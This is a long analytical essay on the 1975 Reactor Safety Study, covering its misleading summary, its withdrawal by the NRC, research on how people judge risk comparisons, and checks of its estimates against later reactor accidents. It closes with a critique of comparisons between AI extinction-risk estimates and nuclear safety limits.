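The Reactor Safety Study team wrote that the consequences of reactor accidents would be "no larger, and in many cases much smaller" than those of other accidents. In the main report, it estimated that the largest accident would cause 3,300 early deaths and could cause up to 45,000 cancer deaths over 30 years. No American disaster on the team's lists had killed more than 6,000 people. The claim is therefore true for early deaths, but if cancer deaths are included, it is true only in comparison with the parts of the other accidents' curves that the team had extrapolated or calculated.

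The team also wrote that the increase in cancers would be "difficult to detect" even after a large accident. In the summary, it gave the number of cancers per year and noted that most would occur over a few decades, but did not multiply the two to get a total.

The summary gives the risk to an individual as one in 5 billion a year but omits the main report's warning about the limits of such averages.

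The summary's answer to the question of what a core melt would most likely do is the most misleading of these passages, although it is accurate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed a table of the "most likely consequences", which lists fewer than one death, fewer than one injury, fewer than one cancer death a year and less than $1 million in property damage. Other numbers in the summary show how much this leaves out:

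- The team expected 2 deaths and 20 injuries a year from 100 reactors, with one core melt every 200 years. That makes an average of 400 deaths and 4,000 injuries per core melt.
- It put the chance of an accident that would force people to leave 20 square miles at one in 100,000 per reactor-year, which is one core melt in five.
- It gave the same chance for an accident that would cause $150 million in damage.

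The most likely result of a core melt differs so much from the average because a small share of core melts causes nearly all the harm. To understand how bad a core melt could be, readers need the average and the worst cases as well as the most likely result.

The team also gave the core-melt rate in the summary as "about one in 20,000", without a range. It admitted that it could not prove it had found every possible accident. It also explained that the graphs covered only deaths soon after an accident, but it put this in a footnote, which was a poor place for such an important limit.

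The NRC dropped more of these qualifications in its press release, parts of which it reprinted in 1979. The team had written that other events were about 10,000 times more likely to cause "large numbers of fatalities". The NRC changed this to say that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to produce "fatal accidents". This is wrong even by the study's numbers, since ordinary accidents that kill one or two people happen tens of thousands of times a year. It also understates the team's case for reactors, which suggests carelessness more than bias.

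In the same release, the NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and said its overall conclusion was that the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks. In the passages the NRC reprinted, he did not mention the team's statement that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable.

### From publication to the Lewis review

In 1972, at the start of the study, the AEC's chairman told Congress that it would provide a basis for recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Congress renewed the act at the end of 1975, two months after the final report came out. Saul Levine, who had run the study, compared its results with the existing regulations and found some of them too strict and others inadequate. He relied on the study's detailed accident sequences, not on its comparison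 with hurricanes and air crashes.

Opponents of nuclear power thought that the government was treating the study as proof that reactors were safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had already commented on the study's draft, challenged the NRC's position in an independent review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). That year it also published Daniel Ford's history of federal safety studies. Wellock quotes from this history a question that the AEC's Stephen Hanauer asked when he was recruiting Rasmussen: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

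In March 1977, Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC that there was "widespread belief" that the study had created "a misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness of its conclusions". He wanted a new summary, but the NRC set up the Lewis group instead and left the original unchanged.

Lewis and colleagues called the Executive Summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" because it did not show the full consequences of accidents or sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the probabilities. They concluded that it had therefore "lent itself to misuse". They also found that people had used the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, a question the study could not settle.

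The group's explanation was that the team had written the summary for the wrong audience. An executive summary normally tells a busy decision maker what is in a report, but the team had written for the public, in what the group called a "generally soothing tone". Lewis told the commissioners that the document was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a summary, and that the team should not have attached it to the report. The group would have preferred to put the comparison in a separate document, though it thought even that was open to argument.

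A separate document might also have improved the technical review. The group thought the summary and two chapters of the main report gave the impression that the risks were acceptable. Reviewers therefore responded with opinions about nuclear power as well as corrections to the calculations, and the group wrote that this had "corrupted" the review on both sides. Some NRC staff had become defensive, an attitude the group described as a "siege mentality".

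The summary was hard to check against the full report, which was nearly a foot thick and had no index or consecutive page numbers. Readers had to follow a single subject from the main report to one appendix and then another. About 30 pages on common cause failures appeared in both the main report and an appendix, with no note that they were the same. The group considered these problems a major failing because outside experts could not trace the results and so could not confirm them. It recommended that future teams separate technical review from social commentary at the start, allow enough time, and keep the supporting documents available.

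### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The NRC (1979) issued its policy statement on 18 January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. It accepted the group's findings and made a different decision on each part of the study.

| Subject | What the commission decided |
|---|---|
| Executive Summary | Withdrew all past endorsement, "explicit or implicit" |
| Estimate of the overall risk | Stopped regarding the number as reliable |
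| Probabilities of particular accidents | Allowed staff to use them to compare designs or rules, but not as the main basis for a decision |
| Model of deaths and damage | Barred it as a basis for licensing individual sites until staff had refined and tested it |
| Outside review of the study | Agreed that it had been inadequate and promised to correct this in future work |
| Event trees and fault trees | Supported wider use where the data were good enough |

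The commission still allowed the study's risks to be compared with other hazards. But it told its staff that anyone who used the study's overall curves or tables to do so must point out the wide range of uncertainty and the difficulty of being highly confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience". This requirement is worded almost the same as a dissenting footnote in the Lewis report, which only Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, had signed. The commission did not withdraw the main report or claim that reactors were more dangerous than the team had estimated.

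The commission ordered its staff to send the Lewis report and the new statement to every known recipient of the study, and to attach both to any copy they gave out in future. The staff also had to review past letters, statements and licensing decisions to see how much these had relied on the study's numbers.

The newspapers simplified the withdrawal much as the press release had simplified the study. Bartel quotes headlines in which the *Washington Post* reported that the NRC had called the 1975 report "unreliable" and the *New York Times* reported that it had revoked support for the study. In fact the commission had said that one number was not reliable and withdrawn its endorsement of one section, while calling for more use of the methods.

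Lewis told the commissioners in person that the uncertainties were too large for the study to help him say anything useful about civilian reactors. His group's report was more favourable and praised the study for showing which accidents matter most. The two views are compatible if Lewis was talking about the absolute level of risk.

### Does a smaller risk have to be accepted?

Many readers took the summary to argue that people should accept reactors because they already accept the greater risks of cars, aircraft and hurricanes. The team didn't state that conclusion. Its declared aim was "perspective", but it also hoped to help the country decide how far to rely on nuclear power, and it is hard to see how the comparison could help with that decision unless something like this argument is sound.

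Comparing risks can be useful because few people have any feeling for a probability of one in 100 million, and a familiar hazard gives them a reference point. Comparisons can also expose inconsistent spending. If a country spends heavily to remove a tiny risk and neglects a large one, more people die than necessary.

Chauncey Starr, the engineering dean whose ideas had inspired the AEC's comparison, wanted to go further and use historical records to work out how much risk society accepts in return for a given benefit. He thought this method, which he proposed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), could roughly answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" By his calculations, nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology, and he blamed overcautious experts for a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs".

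Starr's results show that comparing reactors directly with cars favors reactors too much. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk, per hour of exposure, from activities they choose than from those imposed on them, and that they accept more risk when the benefit is larger. Driving is mostly a choice and living near a reactor mostly isn't, so by his estimate the car risk should be divided by about 1,000 before the comparison. Hours of exposure also matter, because people drive for perhaps an hour a day but live near a reactor for all 24.

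Reactors still pass this test. On the summary's early-death figures, the yearly risk from cars is 1.25 million times the risk from reactors. Per hour of exposure, the ratio is about 30 million, or 30,000 after dividing by 1,000. On the team's other table, which includes delayed cancers, the ratio is 2,100 per year and about 50,000 per hour, or about 50 after the same division. That margin is comfortable if the study's central estimate is right, but it would disappear if the study underestimated reactor risk by a factor of 100.

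Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's approach by asking people directly, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They recruited 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. The participants rated the benefits and risks of 30 activities and technologies, and said how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable. They also rated each risk on nine qualities, such as whether people choose it, understand it, can control it or dread it.

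The participants thought that many existing risks were too high. This undermines the first premise of the argument, because people may put up with a risk they have not accepted when they have no alternative or no say in the matter. The participants tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, as Starr had found, but also from activities whose risks were familiar, well understood and controllable. These qualities tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate using historical death rates.

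In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported how different groups ranked 30 items by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first. Experts put it 20th, and their rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year. In related work, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that although people gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all for an average year, more than a quarter of them expected 100,000 deaths or more in a disastrous one. The largest accident in the Reactor Safety Study had 3,300 early deaths, so much of the disagreement was about how bad the worst case could be, which the table of yearly averages did not address.

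The participants in these surveys were a small, civic-minded group from one town. A defender of Starr could also reply that the surveys show what people feel, not whether they are right. That reply is somewhat persuasive about dread, which better information might reduce, but much less so about voluntariness or the sharing of benefits. Someone who knows all the probabilities can still object to bearing a risk so that people in another state can have cheaper electricity.

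In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer drew a limit curve for reactor accidents that required large accidents to be disproportionately rare, because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones. The 1975 graphs show the estimated frequency of large accidents, but the "10,000 times" claim does not give them extra weight.

Lewis and colleagues made the related objection that cars, air travel and hurricanes each have "an entirely different risk and benefit profile" from nuclear power. The practical choice is between nuclear power and other ways of generating electricity, and the group recommended that the government assess the risks of the alternatives. Such a comparison might have favoured reactors, because coal plants kill people through air pollution in normal operation, and the 1975 graphs left those deaths out.

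### Experiments on risk comparisons

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual on risk communication for managers of chemical plants. They sorted 14 kinds of risk comparison into five ranks, from those the public would accept most readily to those it would rarely accept. They based the ranking on judgment and experience, not on an experiment. The table below adds examples from reactor safety to their ranking to show where the 1975 comparisons would fall.

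| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Example for reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against a standard, or as different people estimate it | The worst case of 1957 (3,400 deaths) beside that of 1975 (3,300) |
| 2 | Doing something or not, alternative solutions, or the same risk in other places | A nuclear plant beside a coal plant |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one source of a harm beside all its sources | 170 extra cancer deaths a year beside the normal 17,000 |
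| 4 | Risk beside cost or benefit, or beside other causes of the same harm | Deaths per unit of electricity |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Reactors beside meteors, hurricanes and air crashes |

On this ranking, the study's best-known graphs made the kind of comparison that people are least likely to accept.

Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the ranking in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They asked four groups to rate how acceptable they found the 14 statements that Covello, Sandman and Slovic had written as examples. The ratings had no correlation with the predicted order. This is good evidence against the ranking as a general rule, so the manual doesn't prove that the 1975 comparison was bound to offend. But the participants were judging statements about someone else's chemical plant. People who live near a plant and distrust the company might react differently, and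 the manual's advice was for managers who had to face them.

Whether people find a comparison acceptable is a separate question from whether it helps them understand a risk. *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception in High- and Low-Numerate Individuals* (2009), by Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers, tested understanding with 257 people from the general population. Each person saw a "risk ladder", a chart of increasing levels of radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, with a low, medium or high level marked. Half of the charts also gave the number of cigarettes with the same risk. With the cigarette comparison, participants generally judged the high level as riskier than the low one, whether or not they were good with numbers. Without it, the less numerate participants distinguished the levels much less well.

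The smoking comparison belongs in the fourth of the five ranks, yet it helped the people who most needed help. Unlike the 1975 graphs, it compared two risks, radon and smoking, that cause the same disease and that researchers know well from large numbers of deaths. Neither experiment used curves for rare disasters on logarithmic axes, so neither can show how readers understood the Reactor Safety Study's figures.

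The AEC's leaders hoped the study would persuade the public that nuclear power was safe, and Wellock judges that it failed to do so. Public support fell throughout the 1970s, but so much else happened to the industry in that decade that the decline is weak evidence about the comparison's effect.

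## Checking the nuclear curve against accidents since 1975

When the Reactor Safety Study came out, American commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years. In January 2026 the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, put the worldwide total at 20,551 reactor-years.

The study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, so a record of that length should contain about one, which makes it a rough test of the rate. The few accidents in the record also help check which failures melt cores, how much radioactivity escapes, and how much land and money are lost. The record is almost no help in checking the early-death frequencies on the fatality graphs.

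### Counting core melts

The study covered light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and keep the chain reaction going. Since 1975, the cores of four large reactors of this kind have melted, at two sites. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, about half of the Unit 2 core melted in March 1979. At Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, an earthquake in March 2011 cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

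American plants account for roughly 5,000 of the world's reactor-years, and light-water reactors for roughly 16,000. An error of 10 per cent in either figure would change little in the table below. The last two columns assume that the study's rate is correct.

| What counts | Reactor-years | Accidents | Observed rate | Expected number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plants | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
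| Light-water reactors, by site | 16,000 | 2 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Light-water reactors, by melted core | 16,000 | 4 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.8 | 1% |
| All reactor types, by site | 20,551 | 3 | 1 in 6,900 | 1.03 | 9% |

For the US row, the expected number of core melts is 0.25, so the Poisson probability of none is e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent, and the probability of one or more is 22 per cent.

The Reactor Safety Study's rate of core melts looks wrong if each melted core is counted separately. It looks somewhat low but consistent with the record if melts at the same site are counted as one. The count by site is the fair test because the three melts at Fukushima had the same cause and so were not independent. The higher rate of one in 4,000 is still the better one for predicting how many cores will melt in future, because a flood or an earthquake can hit several reactors at once.

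Based on the single American accident, the Poisson bounds on the accident rate are about one in 1,000 reactor-years and one in 97,000. The study's rate falls well inside that range. EPRI claimed in 1979 that the study's results were about 12 times too high. If that were true of core melts, the chance of even one in the American record would be about 2 per cent, and the chance of accidents at two light-water sites worldwide would be about 0.2 per cent.

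*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or five if Fukushima counts as three. By its estimate, there should have been only about one, based on a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, which it treats as conservative for light-water reactors. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents in 12,500 reactor-years would be 13 per cent, and the chance of five or more about 1 per cent. The evidence against the models is therefore modest if Fukushima counts as one accident, but strong if it counts as three.

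Three Mile Island is also a doubtful case. The study assumed that a molten core would always escape the containment eventually, but this one stayed inside the reactor vessel. Under a strict reading of the study's definition, the American record contains no core melts. That reading seems too generous, since the team was trying to estimate how often cooling fails badly enough to melt fuel.

The result also depends on when the count stops. American plants had run for only about 430 reactor-years by the end of 1979, and at the study's rate the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 per cent. Stopping the count just after an accident exaggerates the risk, so the longer record is better. But most of the later reactor-years come from plants that their owners changed because of Three Mile Island, so their good record is weak evidence about the 1975 plants the team analysed.

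### Small leaks and operators

The accident at Three Mile Island began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, which left the reactor without its normal means of removing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, so the cooling circuit slowly lost water. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the circuit was too full and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically.

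The Three Mile Island accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, which the study had rated as more important than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, noted that it was of the type the study had found most probable for a similar reactor. A later review committee, chaired by Herbert Kouts, who had also sat on the Lewis group, called the accident in effect a confirmation of a prediction. The NRC's staff director sent the committee's report to the commissioners with a covering paper, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990).

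The study's figures for Surry make a core melt about seven times as likely to start with a small break as with a large one. Three Mile Island is respectable evidence for that ranking, though one accident can support it only so far. It is not evidence for the study's total core melt probability.

The team's trees mostly covered operators who fail to do something they should. At Three Mile Island the operators switched off equipment that was working properly, which engineers call an "error of commission". The Lewis group had suspected that the team might have overlooked such sequences. Eleven years after the accident, the Kouts committee still listed errors of commission among the omissions from the NRC's newest risk study.

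The study was less accurate about how much radioactive material would escape. The containment building held, and very little iodine reached the air. According to the committee, several people independently noticed within a year that the release was far smaller than the study implied, which prompted the NRC to rework its estimates. Cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion, but almost none of that would have appeared in the study's property damage graph, because it leaves out damage to the reactor itself.

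### Near misses

Core melts are rare, but partial failures are common and can be used to estimate the risk of core damage. J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka did this in a 1982 report for the NRC on accident "precursors" from 1969 to 1979. They selected 169 of about 19,400 reports of abnormal events and estimated the probability of severe core damage for each event, given what had already failed. They added up these probabilities and divided by 432 reactor-years, which gave between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

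The study's rate is 0.05 per 1,000 reactor-years, so the precursor estimate was 34 to 90 times higher. If the precursor estimate had been correct and the rate had not changed, American plants would have had 8 to 22 such accidents in 5,000 reactor-years.

Three events made up most of the total: the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, Three Mile Island, and a 1978 accident at the Rancho Seco plant in California, where the control room lost many of its instruments. The result therefore depended heavily on how the analysts judged the chance of recovery in those three cases. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body with no reason to exaggerate the risk, reworked the main cases and got a rate tens of times lower, near one in 10,000. That is still twice the Reactor Safety Study's rate.

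The precursor method shares a weakness with the study, because analysts still need event trees to work out what might have happened next. Its advantage is that it starts from actual failures, including combinations that nobody had thought to put in an event tree.

### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 was of a type the study did not cover. It used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water only as a coolant. At low power, the reaction sped up when water boiled away, whereas losing water slows the reaction in a light-water reactor. Chernobyl also had no American-style containment building. Including the accident in a test of the study's one-in-20,000 estimate would be a mistake, though it belongs in any worldwide count of reactor accidents.

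The Chernobyl accident released roughly half of the core's iodine and a third of its caesium, close to the worst releases in the study, which makes it relevant to the consequence estimates. Two workers died in the explosion, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. No member of the public did, even though the authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. The heat of the fire carried the cloud high, and the most concentrated part missed the town. This supports the study's view that even a very large release usually causes few early deaths outside the plant.

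In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people through cancer. Other estimates, which include people exposed to low doses across Europe, are several times higher. A graph of only early public deaths would leave out these delayed deaths and show Chernobyl as zero.

### Land and money at Fukushima

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in the Executive Summary that the largest accident, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year, might force people to leave 290 square miles and would cause about $14 billion of property damage. The area and the damage can both be compared with Fukushima's, with some care about what each figure includes.

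Japan's evacuation zones covered about 440 square miles at their largest, about one and a half times the study's maximum. But Japan also used a stricter limit. The government told people to leave places where they would receive more than 2 rem in a year, whereas the study's limit for towns was 25 rem over 30 years. Because caesium decays and washes into the soil, 30 years of exposure might amount to five or six times the first year's dose, which would make Japan's limit roughly equivalent to 10 to 12 rem over 30 years.

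In 2012 the Japanese government also marked out an inner zone, where the yearly dose exceeded 5 rem and people would not be able to return for years. The same conversion puts the dose there at 25 to 30 rem over 30 years, close to the study's limit. The inner zone covered about 130 square miles, the same as the study's figure for a one-in-a-million accident. With a 10-rem limit, the study's area would grow to about 325 square miles. Japan evacuated 440 square miles, an area set partly by drawing a circle around the plant.

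The land estimate held up well, considering that it came from a model built for American sites. The agreement was partly luck, because although three reactors at Fukushima released radioactivity instead of one, most of it blew out over the Pacific.

The Fukushima accident cost more than the Reactor Safety Study's maximum estimate of $14 billion, which is about $80 billion in 2023 prices. In 2023 Japan's government put the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen. Subtracting 8 trillion for dismantling the plant, which the study would not have counted, leaves 15.4 trillion, or about $110 billion to $140 billion depending on the exchange rate.

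If the property damage curve had been right and had applied to every light-water reactor in the world, the chance of an accident exceeding its maximum in 16,000 reactor-years would have been about one in 60,000.

Several differences make the gap look worse than it is:

- About 9.2 trillion yen is compensation, which includes lost business income and distress and so covers more than the study's costs.
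- Japan set a long-term cleanup goal of 0.1 rem a year. The study's limit averages about 0.8 rem a year.
- Three reactors melted, and the area around the plant is more densely populated than much of rural America.

Counting only decontamination and waste storage, at 6.2 trillion yen, lowers the cost to around $50 billion, or $17 billion per melted reactor. That is below the study's maximum but about three times its figure for a one-in-a-million accident, the one with the matching land area. The study's upper margin on cost was only a factor of two, and the real cost exceeded it, probably because courts and governments decide after an accident what they will pay for, which engineering models handle poorly.

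The same disaster also allows the study's comparison between nuclear accidents and natural hazards. The earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing, while radiation caused no early deaths, as the study's graphs would suggest. The earthquake was among the largest ever recorded, yet it and the tsunami caused about 16.9 trillion yen of physical damage by the government's 2011 estimate, only slightly more than the reactors' off-site costs.

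The study's graphs also leave out deaths caused by the response to an accident, and its model assumed that evacuation would kill no one. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships of the disaster and the evacuation. Many of the dead were elderly people whom rescuers had hurriedly moved out of hospitals and care homes. Not all of those who died were fleeing radiation, but many were.

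### Why early deaths remain untested

The study estimated that an accident with 100 or more early deaths would happen once in 10 million reactor-years. No power reactor of any type has had one. Zero events in 20,551 reactor-years gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/20,551, or about one in 6,900, so the true rate could be almost 1,500 times the study's estimate without conflicting with experience. The rate of accidents with 1,000 or more early deaths could be almost 15,000 times the study's estimate. Testing the 100-death estimate against experience would take something like 30 million reactor-years, or about 70,000 years with today's 415 operating reactors.

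The accidents alone are a weak check on the curve. By the study's numbers, about one core melt in 150 kills ten or more people within a year. Cores have melted at three sites without such a toll among the public, which is consistent with that estimate. But if the share were one in five, the chance of three such outcomes in a row would still be about 50 per cent.

The rest of the evidence about the far end of the curve has to come from better calculations.

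### How later official studies moved the numbers

The NRC published NUREG-1150, a full successor to the Reactor Safety Study, in 1990. Analysts from several laboratories studied five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. They gave probability distributions with means as well as medians. Where data were poor, they formally collected the opinions of expert panels to describe the uncertainty.

The review was also far better than in 1975. Three formal peer reviews in the United States found defects in the first draft, from February 1987, that were serious enough for the NRC to have the analysis redone. The Kouts committee, which included members from Germany, Sweden and Britain, then reviewed the second draft in public meetings. Rasmussen was also a member, so the committee was not wholly independent of the earlier work.

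The table compares the new results with the old ones. The core-damage figures are medians and exclude fires and earthquakes. The early-death figures are yearly averages per reactor.

| | 1975 study | NUREG-1150 |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, Surry | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Core damage, Peach Bottom | 1 in 34,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| Early deaths, Surry | 0.00003 (average for all plants) | about 0.000002 |
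| Early deaths, Peach Bottom | 0.00003 (average for all plants) | about 0.00000003 |

Part of the drop reflects safer plants. At Surry, the owner had connected the two units' emergency water systems so that each could back up the other. The changes more than offset a new cause of small leaks that the analysts had found, pump seal failure, which made such leaks ten times as likely. At Peach Bottom, the owner had arranged to vent the containment and had improved the plant's response to a failed shutdown. New calculations of how the reactor behaves accounted for the rest.

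The containment results changed even more. According to the Kouts committee, NUREG-1150 estimated that Surry's containment would stay intact in 82 per cent of core-damage accidents, compared with none in the 1975 study. It estimated that Peach Bottom's containment would fail early or be bypassed in 57 per cent, down from 100 per cent.

NUREG-1150 estimated an average of about 0.0001 early deaths a year for the Zion plant, on Lake Michigan north of Chicago. That was roughly three times the 1975 average and thousands of times the figure for Peach Bottom. Zion's owner promised changes to make the accidents responsible for this risk less frequent.

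The uncertainty bands did not widen much. From 1975 to 1990, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median core-damage rate fell from 5.8 to 5.6 for Surry and rose from 4.5 to 6.8 for Peach Bottom. This is hard to reconcile with the Lewis group's judgment that the 1975 bounds were greatly understated, unless the later bounds were also too narrow. The Kouts committee gave reasons to think they were. It listed sabotage, ageing equipment, accidents that begin at low power or during shutdown, and the quality of a plant's management as missing or incomplete, and three of the five plants had no analysis of fires and earthquakes. The committee advised caution about very low core-damage rates and put more trust in estimates that rely on a strong containment than in those that rely on a tiny chance of core damage.

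The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2012) re-examined Surry and Peach Bottom. It modelled a few of the most important accidents in more detail instead of calculating the whole risk. Most were station blackouts, in which a plant loses both grid power and its backup generators. It estimated that a long blackout would damage the core about once in 50,000 reactor-years at Surry and once in 330,000 at Peach Bottom. In the models, the accidents developed more slowly and released less radioactivity than older studies had assumed, and people had time to leave. The calculated risk of early death was essentially zero.

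If that is right, the nuclear line on the 1975 fatality graphs should be much lower than the team drew it, and might not reach 1,000 deaths. But the result covers only the selected accidents and one reactor at a time, and it assumes that nearly everyone close to the plant evacuates as planned. The analysts could check parts of their models against experiments and Three Mile Island, which Rasmussen's team could not do, but neither group had an accident with a large early death toll to check against.

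### The argument after Fukushima

Before Fukushima, the NRC's advisers were confident that the models were nearly complete. In 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists had called the plants' risk studies seriously flawed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report*, rejected most of the criticism, writing that, with so many analysts at work, it was "unlikely that any major contributors to risk have not been identified". It conceded that some risk studies were deficient, that most treated fires and shutdowns less thoroughly than accidents at full power, and that the public could not see the up-to-date versions.

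*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, which Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote for the NRC, describes two complaints that critics made about risk models after 2011. The critics said that the models gave much lower accident rates than a simple count of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that the models had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. George Apostolakis, a commissioner who had served on the Kouts committee, thought that the count was oversimplified and that critics who complained about prediction misunderstood what the models are for.

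Two decades before the Fukushima accident, NUREG-1150 identified station blackout, the kind of accident that occurred there, as the largest contributor to core damage at Peach Bottom. Peach Bottom has boiling water reactors with the same general type of containment as Fukushima Units 1 to 3. Fukushima's owner underestimated how often a tsunami would cause a blackout. It had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that came was about 14 metres high. Such an error makes the calculated total accident frequency too low, and critics compared that total with the number of accidents that had occurred.

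Simple counts have the opposite fault: they treat all reactors and all decades alike. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by applying elements of the risk models to real precursor events, mainly at second-generation Western reactors. They found major improvement since Three Mile Island, and a recent core-damage rate similar to the values plants report. This is the best evidence that the models are now about right for those plants. They also cautioned that the models have defects, especially when used to calculate an absolute total. One of the four researchers worked for a nuclear plant.

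*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), an earlier paper with two of the same researchers, looks much more pessimistic because it measures cost. It compiled 174 accidents since 1946 and found that the rate of costly ones per operating reactor had fallen since the 1970s. But Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 per cent of all the damage. From the pattern of losses, the paper estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, as costly as Chernobyl within 27, and as costly as Fukushima within 50.

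The Fukushima estimate is about 0.014 such accidents a year, or one in 30,000 reactor-years with today's number of reactors. The 1975 study put the chance of its largest property loss at one in a billion per reactor-year. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette include damage to the plant, cover every type of reactor, and have an estimate of the tail that is determined by a few huge losses. None of these differences comes close to explaining the 30,000-fold gap.

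Japanese plant owners have since had to repeat their risk assessments every five years. For the pressurized water reactors that have restarted, their estimates of core damage, including from earthquakes and tsunamis, mostly fall between one accident per million reactor-years and one per 100,000, which is lower than for comparable plants abroad. If every light-water reactor in the world had had a rate even at the upper end of this range, the chance of accidents at two sites by now would have been about 1 per cent. The restarted plants have better flood protection and more backup power than Fukushima had, so past accidents don't refute the estimates, but it will be decades before experience can support them.

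## Comparing AI risks with familiar hazards

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check estimates of that risk against past accidents, as they can to a limited extent for reactors. People still compare AI with other dangers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading figures in the field, that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no numbers, but researchers and company heads have since put numbers on AI risk, and some people have compared them with the risk limits for reactors and aircraft.

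### A ratio of millions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the risks of AI and nuclear power at a conference in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said engineers at leading AI companies had told him they put the risk of human extinction from their work at 60 to 70 per cent. He concluded that the AI industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

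His figures don't give that ratio, since 60 or 70 per cent divided by one in 10 million is 6 or 7 million. A limit of one in 100 million and probabilities of 10 to 50 per cent would give it, so he may have had other numbers in mind. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a similar argument from Russell with a limit of one in a million, which would make the ratio ten times smaller.

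The bigger problem is that the two figures have different units. The nuclear limit applies to one plant for one year, while the engineers' figure covers the whole world and has no time period. Suppose the engineers' figure refers to the next 30 years. If each of the world's 415 reactors just met the limit, the chance of at least one failure in that time would be about 0.12 per cent. The engineers' figure is about 500 times higher than that, not millions of times.

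The nuclear limit is also a requirement, and plant owners show by calculation that they meet it. Light-water reactors have had core melts at two sites in about 16,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of another somewhere in the next 30 years would be nearly 80 per cent, which is higher than the engineers' figure for extinction. Today's plants are probably safer than the record suggests, but the ratio of the extinction figure to the nuclear one ranges from 7 million to less than one, depending on which nuclear number is used.

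This is not reassuring about AI, because a core melt doesn't kill everyone on Earth. Russell's basic point also holds without a ratio. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. If the engineers are even roughly right, the risk from AI is far too high by any standard that people apply elsewhere. The comparison cannot show whether they are right, and the evidence for their figure is a second-hand report of unnamed people's opinions.

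Named people's estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", although neither event has a historical record. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Because the estimates don't all describe the same event, their range is not an uncertainty band like the ones under the 1975 graphs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree on the likelihood of losing control of AI.

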